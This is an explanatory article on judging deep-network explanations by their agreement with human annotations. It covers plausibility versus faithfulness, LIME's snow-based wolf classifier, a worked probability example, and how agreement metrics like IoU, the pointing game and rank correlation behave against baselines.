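# Judging explanations of deep networks by their agreement with people: plausibility and faithfulness

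## What an explanation of a deep network claims

Deep networks are the computer models behind most current systems that recognise images or handle language. They learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and nobody can tell from a network's millions of learned numbers why it gave one answer and not another. The field of explainable AI (XAI) tries to find these reasons. Its methods take a network and one of its outputs and return an explanation, most often a picture or a list of words showing which parts of the input mattered. Checking such an explanation is difficult because one would already have to know what the network did, so researchers often make the easier check of whether the explanation matches what a person would have pointed to.

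In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. They picked twenty training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On sixty further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

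Suppose this classifier labels a wolf in the snow correctly, and two explanation methods each produce a map of what mattered. One map highlights the animal, and the other highlights only the snow. The animal map is wrong about what the classifier used, but most people would call it the better explanation, because wolves differ from huskies in face and build rather than in setting.

The snow map is real, though the animal map is invented for the comparison. Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, produced the snow map for a picture of a husky that the classifier had called a wolf. The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, first without maps and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Animal maps would have looked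 better to the students but would not have warned them about the snow.

### How methods make attribution maps

A photograph enters a network as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer multiplies these by learned numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The next layer does the same to the results, and so on, often through dozens of layers. At the end stands one score for each possible answer, say 0.9 for wolf and 0.1 for husky. During training, a program runs labelled examples through the network and nudges every weight in the direction that raises the score of the correct label. Nothing in this procedure lays down which pixels should carry the answer. If snow separates the training pictures as well as fur does, snow will do. (The wolf classifier was a light version of all this: a single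 weighted sum, trained on features that an early layer of Google's Inception network had computed.)

An attribution map, also known as a heatmap or saliency map, gives each part of the input a score meant to show how much that part mattered to the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat such a map as a claim that some parts of the input were more relevant to the model's decision than others. They add that this claim usually assumes each part contributes independently of the rest. That assumption can be false. For example, if snow counts towards "wolf" only when a dark shape stands in front of it, no single score for the snow can express that dependence.

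One way to make a map is to use gradients. If *f*(*x*) is the wolf score that the network gives to picture *x*, we compute the derivative ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ for each pixel value *x*ᵢ. This is the rate at which the score would change if that value changed slightly, and the larger the rate, the brighter we paint the pixel. The calculation is fast because training already relies on similar derivatives. However, *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) points out that gradients can become too small to be informative far from the border between two answers. A slight change to the snow then barely changes the score, even if the score depends heavily on the snow being there.

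Other methods leave parts out. The simplest covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how far the score drops. LIME is more elaborate. It cuts the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out a random selection, records the wolf score, and repeats this many times with other selections. Then it fits a simple formula to the recorded scores,

*g*(*z*) = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … ,

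where *z*ⱼ is 1 if patch *j* is visible and 0 if it is grey. Variants close to the original picture count for more in the fit, and only a handful of patches may have a weight other than zero. The fitted *w*ⱼ is the score of patch *j*. In 2016 this took about ten minutes for one prediction of the Inception network. Ribeiro and colleagues also name a case that defeats it: if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of patches explains the label, because the tone is everywhere.

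Some networks already contain numbers that look like a map, called attention weights. At certain steps, these networks compute a weight for each word or image region, with all the weights adding up to one, and pass on an average in which the parts with larger weights count for more. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that most language models work this way and lists ready-made tools, such as BertViz, for displaying the weights. Reading the weights takes almost no extra work, but researchers dispute whether they show what the output depended on.

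*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025) notes that explanation methods can conflict with one another on the same model and the same input. Someone then has to decide which explanation to believe, and may be tempted to pick the one that looks right.

A rationale is an explanation that selects part of the input, such as a few words or objects, as the reason for the output, instead of scoring the whole input. The term also refers to the words that human annotators highlight as important, as in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) and other papers. Like the snow, a rationale can be irrelevant to the correct answer. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier (not a deep network) to sort newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME returned the words "Posting", "Host"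 and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut because it predicts the answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer correct.

Much of the work on images concerns visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a written question about a picture. In an example from Singh's *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, a system answers "yes" when asked whether there is a moustache in the picture, and "banana" when asked what the moustache is made of. In VQA, the region that matters depends on the question, even when the picture stays the same. People can mark that region, which makes the task convenient for comparing maps with human judgement. A network may still get an answer right without using the region. For example, it may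 answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana because most bananas are yellow. Visual grounding means that the answer does rely on the image regions relevant to the question.

### Convincing, accurate, and right for the right reasons

Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". The model's "reasoning process" is a chain of multiplications, so in practice a map is faithful if it marks what the model relied on to produce its output. Of the two wolf maps, the animal map is plausible but unfaithful, while the snow map is faithful but, at first sight, implausible.

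Jacovi and Goldberg credit the distinction to Herman (2017), whose *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* separates descriptive from persuasive explanations. A descriptive explanation stays as close to the model as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some of that closeness to suit its audience. Herman's example is a decision tree, a branching list of yes-or-no questions, that imitates a more complex model. A tree forty levels deep may imitate the model well but be impossible to follow. Cutting it to ten levels makes it easier to follow but a less accurate imitation. That trade is not dishonest, but Herman worried about its effect on a field that scores explanations by asking people, because people understand and trust what fits their expectations. Methods that fit those expectations score better and get published, and later researchers copy them.

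Herman sorted explanations into two kinds, but a single explanation can be both plausible and faithful, each to some degree. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation, since any summary of a model loses information, and they ask for measures of how faithful a method is on a given task or kind of input. Some authors call plausibility "persuasiveness" or "coherence", and faithfulness "fidelity" or "correctness". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of much newer systems, still divides the evaluation of explanations into plausibility and faithfulness.

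Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. The judge assumes the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction. They argue that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case here. If the model relied on the defendant's postcode, an explanation that cited the postcode would at least make the judge hesitate, but one that cited previous convictions would give the judge no reason to look further.

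A third property, being right for the right reasons, belongs to the model rather than to its explanation. Ross and colleagues call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, but right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also generalise well and conform to what experts know about the problem. A single prediction is right for the right reasons if it is correct and rests on the evidence that makes it correct. Ross and colleagues cite a model for prioritising pneumonia patients, which had learned that asthma lowers the risk of returning to hospital. The pattern existed in the records because patients with asthma had received better care from the start, but it was a dangerous rule for deciding who needs care. Similarly, the wolf classifier got eight of the ten pictures in the student experiment right, but it relied on the background for all eight.

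The three properties can come apart even on a single photograph. In the table, a model has correctly labelled a wolf standing in snow.

| The model relied on | The map marks | Plausible? | Faithful? | Right for the right reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the animal | the animal | yes | yes | yes |
| the animal | the snow | no | no | yes |
| the snow | the snow | no | yes | no |
| the snow | the animal | yes | no | no |
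| the snow | a tree at the edge | no | no | no |

A person looking at a map can see only what is in the second column. The animal map looks plausible, but it occurs once with a sound model and an accurate explanation and once with neither, so the person can't tell from the map which case applies. The snow map looks wrong, but it may be an accurate explanation of a bad model or an inaccurate explanation of a good one. Dembinsky and colleagues draw a similar grid, crossing correct and flawed models with correct and flawed explanations, and mark only one of its four cells as a case where judging by eye leads to the right conclusion.

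### How often researchers rely on plausibility

Judging explanations by their plausibility is common. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only individual examples that look reasonable, which is also an appeal to plausibility, though an unquantified one. 181 papers (58%) included some quantitative evaluation. According to *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), which draws on this review, plausibility was the most used of the twelve criteria surveyed, appearing in 68 of the 181 papers (37.6%).

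The figure is probably a little high as a count of comparisons with human judgement, because Nauta and colleagues' "coherence" label also covers papers that check whether several explanation methods agree with each other. Their overview has only ten such papers, and about sixty that compare explanations with expectations based on domain knowledge.

The closest thing to a newer count is a review by Dembinsky and colleagues, who searched the literature up to January 2025 and found 362 publications proposing ways to score explanations automatically. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a reference answer. This doesn't show whether the habit of judging explanations by their agreement with people has grown or shrunk, because the review counts proposals rather than use, and its largest group mixes human annotations with synthetic data designed so that what the model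 should rely on is known in advance. The habit persists for text, at least. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes agreement with human highlights as a common stand-in for plausibility. Practitioners also value plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites a study of 25 machine learning practitioners in which 32% chose their explanation method for its plausibility.

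Most of this scoring happens without anyone looking at the explanations. Annotators mark the image regions or words that matter for each answer once, and a program then computes an agreement score, which measures how closely a map matches the markings. Studies in which people work with the explanations are rarer. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found them in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. That figure is surely too low, because they opened only the 253 papers whose title or abstract mentioned some form of testing with people. Nauta and colleagues, who read every paper in their much smaller set, found user studies in 22%. Suh and colleagues also did not count a paper as having tested its explanations on people if it only compared them with human-annotated data, however high the agreement score.

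## What agreement with people can show

When an attribution map marks the region that people marked, researchers often conclude that the model was right for the right reasons. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) describes this as an ordinary use of explanation methods. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of networks that process graphs, also treats human rationales as the ground truth for whether a model is right for the right reasons. But it objects to calling the resulting score "accuracy", because a map can resemble a human rationale without reflecting the model's own reasoning.

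Two inferences lead from a map's agreement with human annotations to the conclusion that the model had the right reason for its prediction. The first is that the model relied on the marked region, which follows only if the map is faithful. The second is that it relied on that region for the right reason, which can be false even if the map is faithful. Suppose that most huskies in a set of photographs wear collars and no wolf does. A classifier could separate them by the collar, and a faithful map would highlight the collar, which lies inside the outline that annotators drew around the dog.

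People also disagree about which words count as reasons. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues collected highlights from 744 annotators in six groups, defined by age and ethnicity, and found systematic differences between the groups. The explanation maps for 16 language models agreed best with the highlights of older and white annotators. A bigger problem is that an agreement score depends on both the model and the method used to explain it, and doesn't separate the two.

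### One score, two unknowns

If a map misses the region that people marked, the model may have relied on something else, or it may have used that region and the explanation method misreported it. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls this the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. It affects every family of evaluation in that review except one, in which testers explain a model simple enough that they can read each input's importance directly from it. The review is about poor scores, but good scores are ambiguous in the same way.

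An invented example shows how much evidence a match provides. A tester thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the model relies on the object people marked and a 0.5 probability that the method is faithful, and treats the two as independent. If the method is faithful, its map highlights the object 90% of the time when the model uses the object and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If the method is unfaithful, its map highlights the object 80% of the time in both cases, perhaps because it traces whatever stands out in the picture.

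| Model uses the object? | Method faithful? | Probability beforehand | Chance of a match | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| no | yes | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| yes | no | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.200 |
| no | no | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.200 |

The products add up to 0.65, the overall chance of a match. Once the tester has seen a match, the probabilities become

P(model uses the object | match) = (0.225 + 0.200) / 0.65 ≈ 0.65

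P(method is faithful | match) = (0.225 + 0.025) / 0.65 ≈ 0.38

So the match makes the tester somewhat more confident in the model and less confident in the method. Confidence in the method falls because a faithful method produces a match only half the time here (the average of 90% and 10%), while an unfaithful one does so 80% of the time. The inference needs both the model and the method to be sound, and the probability of that has risen only from 0.25 to about 0.35.

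After a miss, the probability that the model uses the object falls to 0.21, and the probability that the method is faithful rises to 0.71. With these numbers, a researcher who rejected methods because their maps missed the object would mostly be rejecting faithful ones.

If the tester knows from other evidence that the method is faithful, only the first two rows apply, and a match raises the probability that the model uses the object to 0.225 / 0.25 = 0.90. If the tester instead knows that the model uses the object, only the first and third rows apply, and a match raises the probability that the method is faithful from 0.5 to just 0.225 / 0.425 ≈ 0.53. The increase is small because an unfaithful map would match almost as often as a faithful one.

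The 80% for unfaithful maps is not far off on some photographs. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) scored maps with a test called the pointing game, which counts a hit when the highest-scoring point of a map lies on an object of the named category. On a standard set of photographs called VOC07, a baseline that always pointed at the centre of the picture, without using any model, scored 69.5%. Gradient maps scored between 76.0% and 79.3%, depending on the network. On COCO, a collection with more crowded scenes, the same baseline scored only 27.7%.

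If we replace the 80% with these rates, the probability that the method is faithful falls to 0.42 after a match at 69.5% and rises to 0.64 after a match at 27.7%. A match is evidence of faithfulness only when this rate is below 50%, the rate at which faithful maps match in the example. An agreement score therefore means little unless we know how often a map made without the model would have matched.

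The two unknowns also make real results hard to interpret. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found that larger language models agreed less with people, contrary to their expectation, although the larger models predicted slightly better. Agreement could have fallen because the larger models relied on words that people don't mark, or because the study's two explanation methods were less faithful on those models, and the agreement scores fit both accounts.

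### Why human judgement makes a poor test of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement. Their first reason is that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, nobody can write a set of correct explanations for a program to score others against. When researchers ask people to rate explanations, they measure plausibility.

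Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out tests that depend on gold labels, the correct answers that people supply. A method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and a test built on correct answers favours maps of what the model *should* have done. The wolf classifier relied on the snow when it called a husky a wolf, but no annotator could have marked evidence that made this answer correct, because it was wrong.

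They also don't accept better decisions by users as a sign of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they would accept more of the correct answers and do better with the system than without it, even though the highlights would not show which words the model had relied on.

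The first of these reasons is slightly too strong. Ribeiro and colleagues could judge the snow map because they had set up the snow as a shortcut themselves. People with that kind of knowledge can judge faithfulness, but an annotator's opinion about what distinguishes a wolf from a husky is not enough.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh make a related argument in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* They accept that human labels are a reasonable ground truth for a prediction task, because the model is supposed to reproduce them. But an explanation method is supposed to show how a particular model reached its output, so its ground truth lies in that model. They compare the method to a telescope or an MRI scanner. By that analogy, scoring maps against human annotations is like grading a telescope by how closely its pictures match what the astronomer expected to see.

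The argument would matter little if models usually relied on what people rely on. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, describe a case where they apparently don't. They trained a language model to 65.7% accuracy on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions. Then they deleted the questions, leaving only the passages and answer options. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, and in 68.4% of the cases it had originally got right. In most of these its confidence fell by less than 0.1. This shows only that the model could reach those answers without the question, and it may still have used the question when it was there. But a person could hardly answer without the question, so a faithful map for this model might well look wrong to an annotator.

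### What improves when the score goes up

Jin and colleagues distinguish three cases by what researchers change to raise agreement. In the first, researchers tune only the model. A gradient map has no adjustable parts of its own, so training for agreement changes the network it explains. If the training works, the network learns to rely on features more like those people use, and it may make fewer mistakes. This improves the model but leaves the explanation method unchanged.

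In another case, researchers keep the model fixed and tune the explanation method or pick the best-scoring one from a list. The model still relies on whatever it relied on before, so the higher score reflects only a change in the maps. The maps also become more convincing when the model's answer is wrong. Jin and colleagues report that, among 16 methods, those with higher agreement gave more of these misleading explanations. In the remaining case, researchers tune both the model and the method, and the score doesn't show how much each change contributed.

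Most comparisons of explanation methods keep the model fixed, so any difference in the scores must come from the methods. But the more faithful method may not score higher. In the probability example, faithful maps score 90% and unfaithful ones 80% if the model uses the object, but faithful maps score only 10% if the model uses the background, while unfaithful ones still score 80%. Someone who doesn't know which the model uses can't tell whether the ranking is right or reversed.

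In a published comparison on ImageNet photographs, class activation maps found the boxes around the labelled objects more often than methods that work backwards from the output. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that if the model had relied on something outside the box, the method with the lower score might have explained it better. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) adds that a method can raise its score simply by pushing attribution towards the foreground, whatever the model does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that even perfect overlap doesn't make a map faithful.

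### The argument from a causal diagram

Jin and colleagues also have a more ambitious argument, meant to show that plausibility cannot indicate faithfulness at all. They draw a diagram of what depends on what. Arrows run from the model and the method to the explanation. The plausibility score depends on the explanation and the human annotation, and the faithfulness score depends on the explanation and the model. If we hold the explanation fixed, the diagram leaves no path between the two scores, so they are independent:

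plausibility ⊥ faithfulness | explanation

They conclude that plausibility is no guide to faithfulness, but this doesn't follow from the diagram, which implies only that the two scores are independent given the explanation. At any given temperature, the errors of two thermometers in a room are independent, yet someone who reads one can predict the other's reading quite well, because both readings depend on the temperature. In the same way, two scores can be independent given the explanation and still be related across the many explanations that an evaluation covers.

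The probability example has the same structure as the diagram. The model and method are independent, together they produce the map, and the match depends only on the map and the annotation. Yet seeing a match lowered the probability that the method was faithful from 0.50 to 0.38, or raised it to 0.53 if we assumed the model used the object. Plausibility and faithfulness are therefore related, but whether a match makes faithfulness more or less likely depends on what the model relies on. This seems a better reason not to measure faithfulness by plausibility than the claim that the two are unrelated.

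A tester always has the explanation in hand and can hold it fixed. On the diagram's assumptions, the score then adds nothing to what the map already shows. But the map itself may be informative about the method, and someone reading a table of average scores has no maps to look at, so the scores may still be informative to them.

The diagram may also be missing an arrow between the human annotation and the model, since both reflect the same world and some networks learn from the annotations directly. If a network tends to rely on what people mark, it is more likely to have used the place a given map highlights when people marked that place too. The two scores are then related even with the explanation held fixed.

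### When agreement is evidence

Ju and colleagues oppose scoring maps against human annotations but concede that the practice has some basis. Methods that use gradients or delete parts of the input don't use human annotations, so if their maps resemble human markings, the resemblance may well come from the model. It may also come from the picture, as the centre-pointing baseline shows, since that baseline uses neither the annotations nor the model. Agreement is therefore evidence about the model only where a map made without the model would rarely match the annotations. It is weaker evidence if researchers trained the method on annotations or chose it for its agreement score, because either makes a match likely whatever the model did.

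Agreement is evidence about the *model* only if the tester also has separate grounds for thinking the map is faithful. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) state this condition in *VisFIS* and observe that earlier work generally assumed it. In their VQA experiments, plausible maps were associated with more accurate answers only when the maps were also faithful. This corresponds to the 0.90 in the example, where a match is strong evidence. Such separate grounds are hard to find, however. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

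Agreement is evidence about the explanation method only if the tester knows what the model relies on, which is rarely possible with ordinary photographs. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, note that good image classifiers have failed to recognise a cow on a beach and have reported a herd of sheep in an empty, hilly landscape. They therefore built a visual question answering test from computer-generated scenes. Each scene contains three to ten simple shapes, placed at random on an identical plain grey surface, so the background can't reveal the answer. A typical question asks what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. For 39,761 of the questions, the answer depends on a single object, and the program that drew the scene supplies that object's exact pixels.

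This setup also makes lucky matches rare. The question selects the object, so a method that ignored the question and picked an object at random would be right between a third and a tenth of the time. If we replace 80% with 20% in the example and assume the model is sure to use the object, a match raises the probability that the method is faithful to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20) ≈ 0.82, instead of 0.53. Arras and colleagues also let objects crowd and partly hide one another, so that a network can't easily recognise a shape from the empty space around it.

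We still have to assume that a network that answers well uses the intended object, but that assumption is reasonable here. The setting is less realistic, though, and a method that is faithful for a network trained on shapes may not be faithful for one trained on photographs.

Lu and Ma (2024) defend agreement more directly in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*. They compared six explanation methods on three text tasks, using the language models BERT and RoBERTa. LIME and a method based on Shapley values did best on faithfulness tests that replace words and record how the model's confidence changes. A Shapley value averages a word's effect on the output over all the orders in which the words could be added. On two of the tasks, both methods also shared more than 60% of their four most important words with a reference ranking.

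GPT-4, another language model, stood in for a human expert and produced the reference ranking. It was given only the text and its label, but its choices scored better on some faithfulness tests than those of methods that use the network itself. For example, on one test with BERT and newsgroup posts, GPT-4 scored 0.58 (higher is better), while the gradient and attention methods scored 0.13 to 0.44. This is probably because these networks relied largely on words a sensible reader would choose. When a network does this, faithful maps will tend to be plausible too.

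The agreement is weaker than it sounds. Over the full rankings, the methods correlated only weakly with GPT-4. The sentences in the two tasks also averaged only seven to nine words, and two random choices of four words from a seven-word sentence overlap by 57% on average. Lu and Ma show that plausibility and faithfulness need not conflict, but this doesn't justify inferring one from the other when the model may be using a shortcut, as Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier did with header words.

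### The causes people read into a highlight

A highlight can mislead even if it is faithful in the usual sense and matches the words people marked. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines text models made of two parts. The first selects some words from the text, and the second receives only those words and gives the answer. Researchers usually call the selected words a faithful highlight because no other text reaches the second part.

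Jacovi and Goldberg invent a film review to show what can go wrong: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the word "Iran" predicts a negative label in the training data even more strongly than "disappointed" does, and that researchers have trained the first part of the model to imitate human highlights when it selects words for the second part. The first part may then reach a negative label because of "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed", the word that people would have marked. The highlight agrees with the annotators and is all that the second part receives, yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the prediction.

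The first part can also pass on its decision without using the meaning of the words, for instance by highlighting the start of a text for one answer and the end for another. To test this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the highlighted words. For one of the methods they tested, the classifier recovered the model's decision on 69% of film reviews, where chance is 50%, and on 41% of news articles, where chance is 25%. They note that this shows only that the second part could use the positions, not that it does.

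They trace such failures to the way people understand explanations of behaviour. We look for a chain of causes, but we also attribute an intention, as when we say that someone drank water because she was thirsty. One reader may take a highlight as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that mattered, while another may take it as evidence, picked out afterwards to support the decision. The two-part models can't guarantee that either interpretation is correct.

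Human annotations are closer to justifications made after the fact. According to Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues, the people who build such datasets typically give annotators the correct label and ask them to mark the words that justify it. Anyone who reads a map as a summary of what caused the output, and checks it against these annotations, is therefore comparing a supposed cause with a justification.

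Jacovi and Goldberg argue that making highlights more plausible would not help, because the person asking for an explanation wants to understand the decision rather than be persuaded of it. They propose changing the order of the steps so that the model first answers from the full text, a selector then picks out some words, and a check confirms that the model gives the same answer from those words alone. A reader can then safely take the highlight as sufficient evidence for the answer, though it may leave out some of what led to it. In the film review, "disappointed" could pass the check, and the reader would still not learn about "Iran".

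## Collecting human annotations and scoring agreement

To score an attribution map against human judgement, researchers ask people to mark the parts of the input that matter, turn the marks into a mask or a ranking, compute an agreement score and compare it with other scores. A different choice at any of these steps can change the result even if the model and its maps stay the same.

### Asking people what matters

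Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, built VQA-HAT (Human ATtention), which for some time was the only set of human attention maps for VQA. Online workers saw a blurred photograph with a question and rubbed the mouse over the parts that would help answer it. Rubbing gradually sharpened the picture, and the sharpened areas became the human attention map.

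The researchers tried three versions of this task. In the first, workers saw only the blurred picture and the question, and had to type an answer. Many stopped sharpening too early. For example, a worker counting players might sharpen two, answer "2" and miss the third. In the second version, workers also saw the correct answer and had to sharpen as little as possible while leaving enough for someone else to answer. They kept sharpening until they found what the answer referred to. The third version added the sharp original. This gave workers the most information but made the task counterintuitive, because they had to imagine what someone who couldn't see the original would need.

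To compare the versions, a second group of people answered the questions from the partly sharpened pictures.

| What the second group saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture sharpened by workers who had only the question | 75.2% |
| Picture sharpened by workers who also had the answer | 78.7% |
| Picture sharpened by workers who had the answer and the original | 71.2% |
| The original picture | 80.0% |

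Das and colleagues gave workers the answer but not the original image. About 800 workers produced attention maps for 58,475 training examples and 1,374 validation examples.

The 78.7% accuracy suggests that the marked regions were nearly enough for a person to answer. But the table doesn't include the accuracy of people who saw only the blur, which may also have been high. Hudson and Manning (2019) note in *GQA* that models can answer half the questions in the underlying VQA dataset without any picture.

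For ordinary object recognition, researchers often use an existing outline of the object, called an object mask or segmentation mask, instead of collecting new annotations. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) asked ten online workers per picture to circle the areas that best represented the named object. They then combined the ten drawings into a graded mask, which gives a pixel more weight the more workers circled it. For living things, workers tended to circle the face, whereas an object mask gives the face and the tail the same weight.

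Mohseni and colleagues scored the same maps of 100 cat and dog pictures against both kinds of mask. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated (*r* = 0.90) but not interchangeable, and they differed most among the highest and lowest scores. The graded masks are also limited because the researchers deleted everything outside the object's outline to correct for shaky hands. If workers had circled the snow around a wolf, the reference would not include it. Mohseni and colleagues assume that the maps are faithful and state that their benchmark doesn't test this.

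### Turning marks into a score

Suppose we divide a picture into a grid of 10 by 10 cells, and people have marked 20 of the 100. An explanation method returns a map, and 12 of its 20 highest-scoring cells are among the marked ones. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of cells in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

IoU = 12 / (20 + 20 − 12) = 12 / 28 ≈ 0.43

Now suppose we ignore the model and draw a blob of 20 cells in the middle of the picture. People tend to ask about things in the middle, so the blob might share 13 cells with the human mask. Its IoU would then be 13 / 27 ≈ 0.48, higher than the map's. The map does look impressive next to 20 random cells, which would share only four cells with the mask on average, for an IoU of about 0.11.

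IoU also depends on how many cells we keep. If we kept the map's top 40 cells instead of 20, the score could not exceed 20 / 40 = 0.5, even if they covered the whole human mask.

Attention mass, which needs no cut-off, is the sum of the map's values inside the marked region divided by the sum over the whole picture. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists it as the "energy-based pointing game", with a box around the object as the marked region. If our map spreads its weight evenly over its 20 cells, its attention mass is 12 / 20 = 0.60. A map that gives every cell in the picture the same weight gets 0.20 here, because the marked region covers a fifth of the grid, but it would get 0.80 if the region covered four fifths. An average over many pictures is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how large the regions are.

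Hudson and Manning use attention mass as a "grounding score" for their VQA dataset, GQA. A program writes the questions from annotated lists of the objects in each photograph, and these annotations identify the region each question or answer refers to. Two networks put about 78% and 82% of their attention on that region when they received the picture as a set of objects detected by another program. In further experiments with a plain grid of image features, the score fell to 43%. Hudson and Manning conclude that object features let a network focus more precisely. But the format also changes where a network can put its attention, since one that receives only detected objects can't put weight on an empty patch of wall. The score from weighting every object or grid cell equally would be a useful baseline for each format.

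The pointing game, described in the previous section, scores a method by the share of its maps whose highest point hits the object. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, a point up to 15 pixels outside the annotated region still counts as a hit. On the VOC07 photographs, always pointing at the centre scored 69.5%. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output score back through the network layer by layer, did worse on one of the networks, at 68.1%. On a harder subset, where the object is small and something from another category is also present, pointing at the centre scored only 42.6%.

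Two agreement scores can also rank the same methods in opposite orders. *Excitation Backprop* has a plain version and a contrastive version, which subtracts the map for "not a zebra" from the map for "zebra". With one network, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game on VOC07, and the plain version scored 79.3%. The researchers then drew a box around the highlighted area in ImageNet photographs and counted an error if its IoU with the annotated box was below 0.5. On this test, the contrastive version failed on 57.0% of the photographs and the plain version on 38.7%. The two tests used different photographs, but they also measure different things, since a map can peak on an object without covering all of it.

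In some of the pointing game's failures, the map highlighted a tap instead of a sink, or ski poles instead of skis. The researchers attributed this to the objects often appearing together, so these maps may still be faithful. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) notes that misses may even be the game's most informative results.

Das and colleagues used rank correlation, which compares the order of the cells instead of their values. We rank all *n* cells in each map and compute

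ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between cell *i*'s two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are reversed and around 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers chose it because a single setting can make a network's attention map more peaked or more diffuse without changing the order.

The formula requires every cell to have its own rank, but people leave large parts of a picture untouched, so many cells tie. Das and colleagues broke these ties by adding tiny random numbers to the human maps, which lowers the scores. On our grid, two people who marked the same 20 cells would get an average rank correlation of only 0.48, because the order within the marked cells and within the unmarked cells would be random. The real maps have more than two levels, so their scores drop less, but even perfect agreement about the region would not give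 a score of 1.

| Score on the 10 by 10 grid | Method's map | Central blob | 20 random cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Attention mass | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Rank correlation, ties broken at random | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

Mohseni and colleagues instead average the absolute difference between map and mask over all pixels and subtract the result from 1. This score needs no cut-off either, but a poor map can still score high when the marked region is small. On our grid, a map with a single bright cell would score 0.81 if the cell was inside the mask and 0.79 if it was outside.

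### What VQA-HAT found, and the centre of the picture

Das and colleagues compared the human maps with the attention weights of two VQA networks. The Stacked Attention Network produced one map per question. The Hierarchical Co-Attention Network, then at the top of a public leaderboard, produced three, based on the question's words, its phrases and the whole question. The comparison also included a saliency model by Judd and colleagues, which predicts, without access to the question, where people look when they view a picture freely for three seconds.

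| Map | Rank correlation with people, all examples | Examples without centre bias |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked Attention | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-Attention, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Co-Attention, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Co-Attention, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Judd saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | not given |

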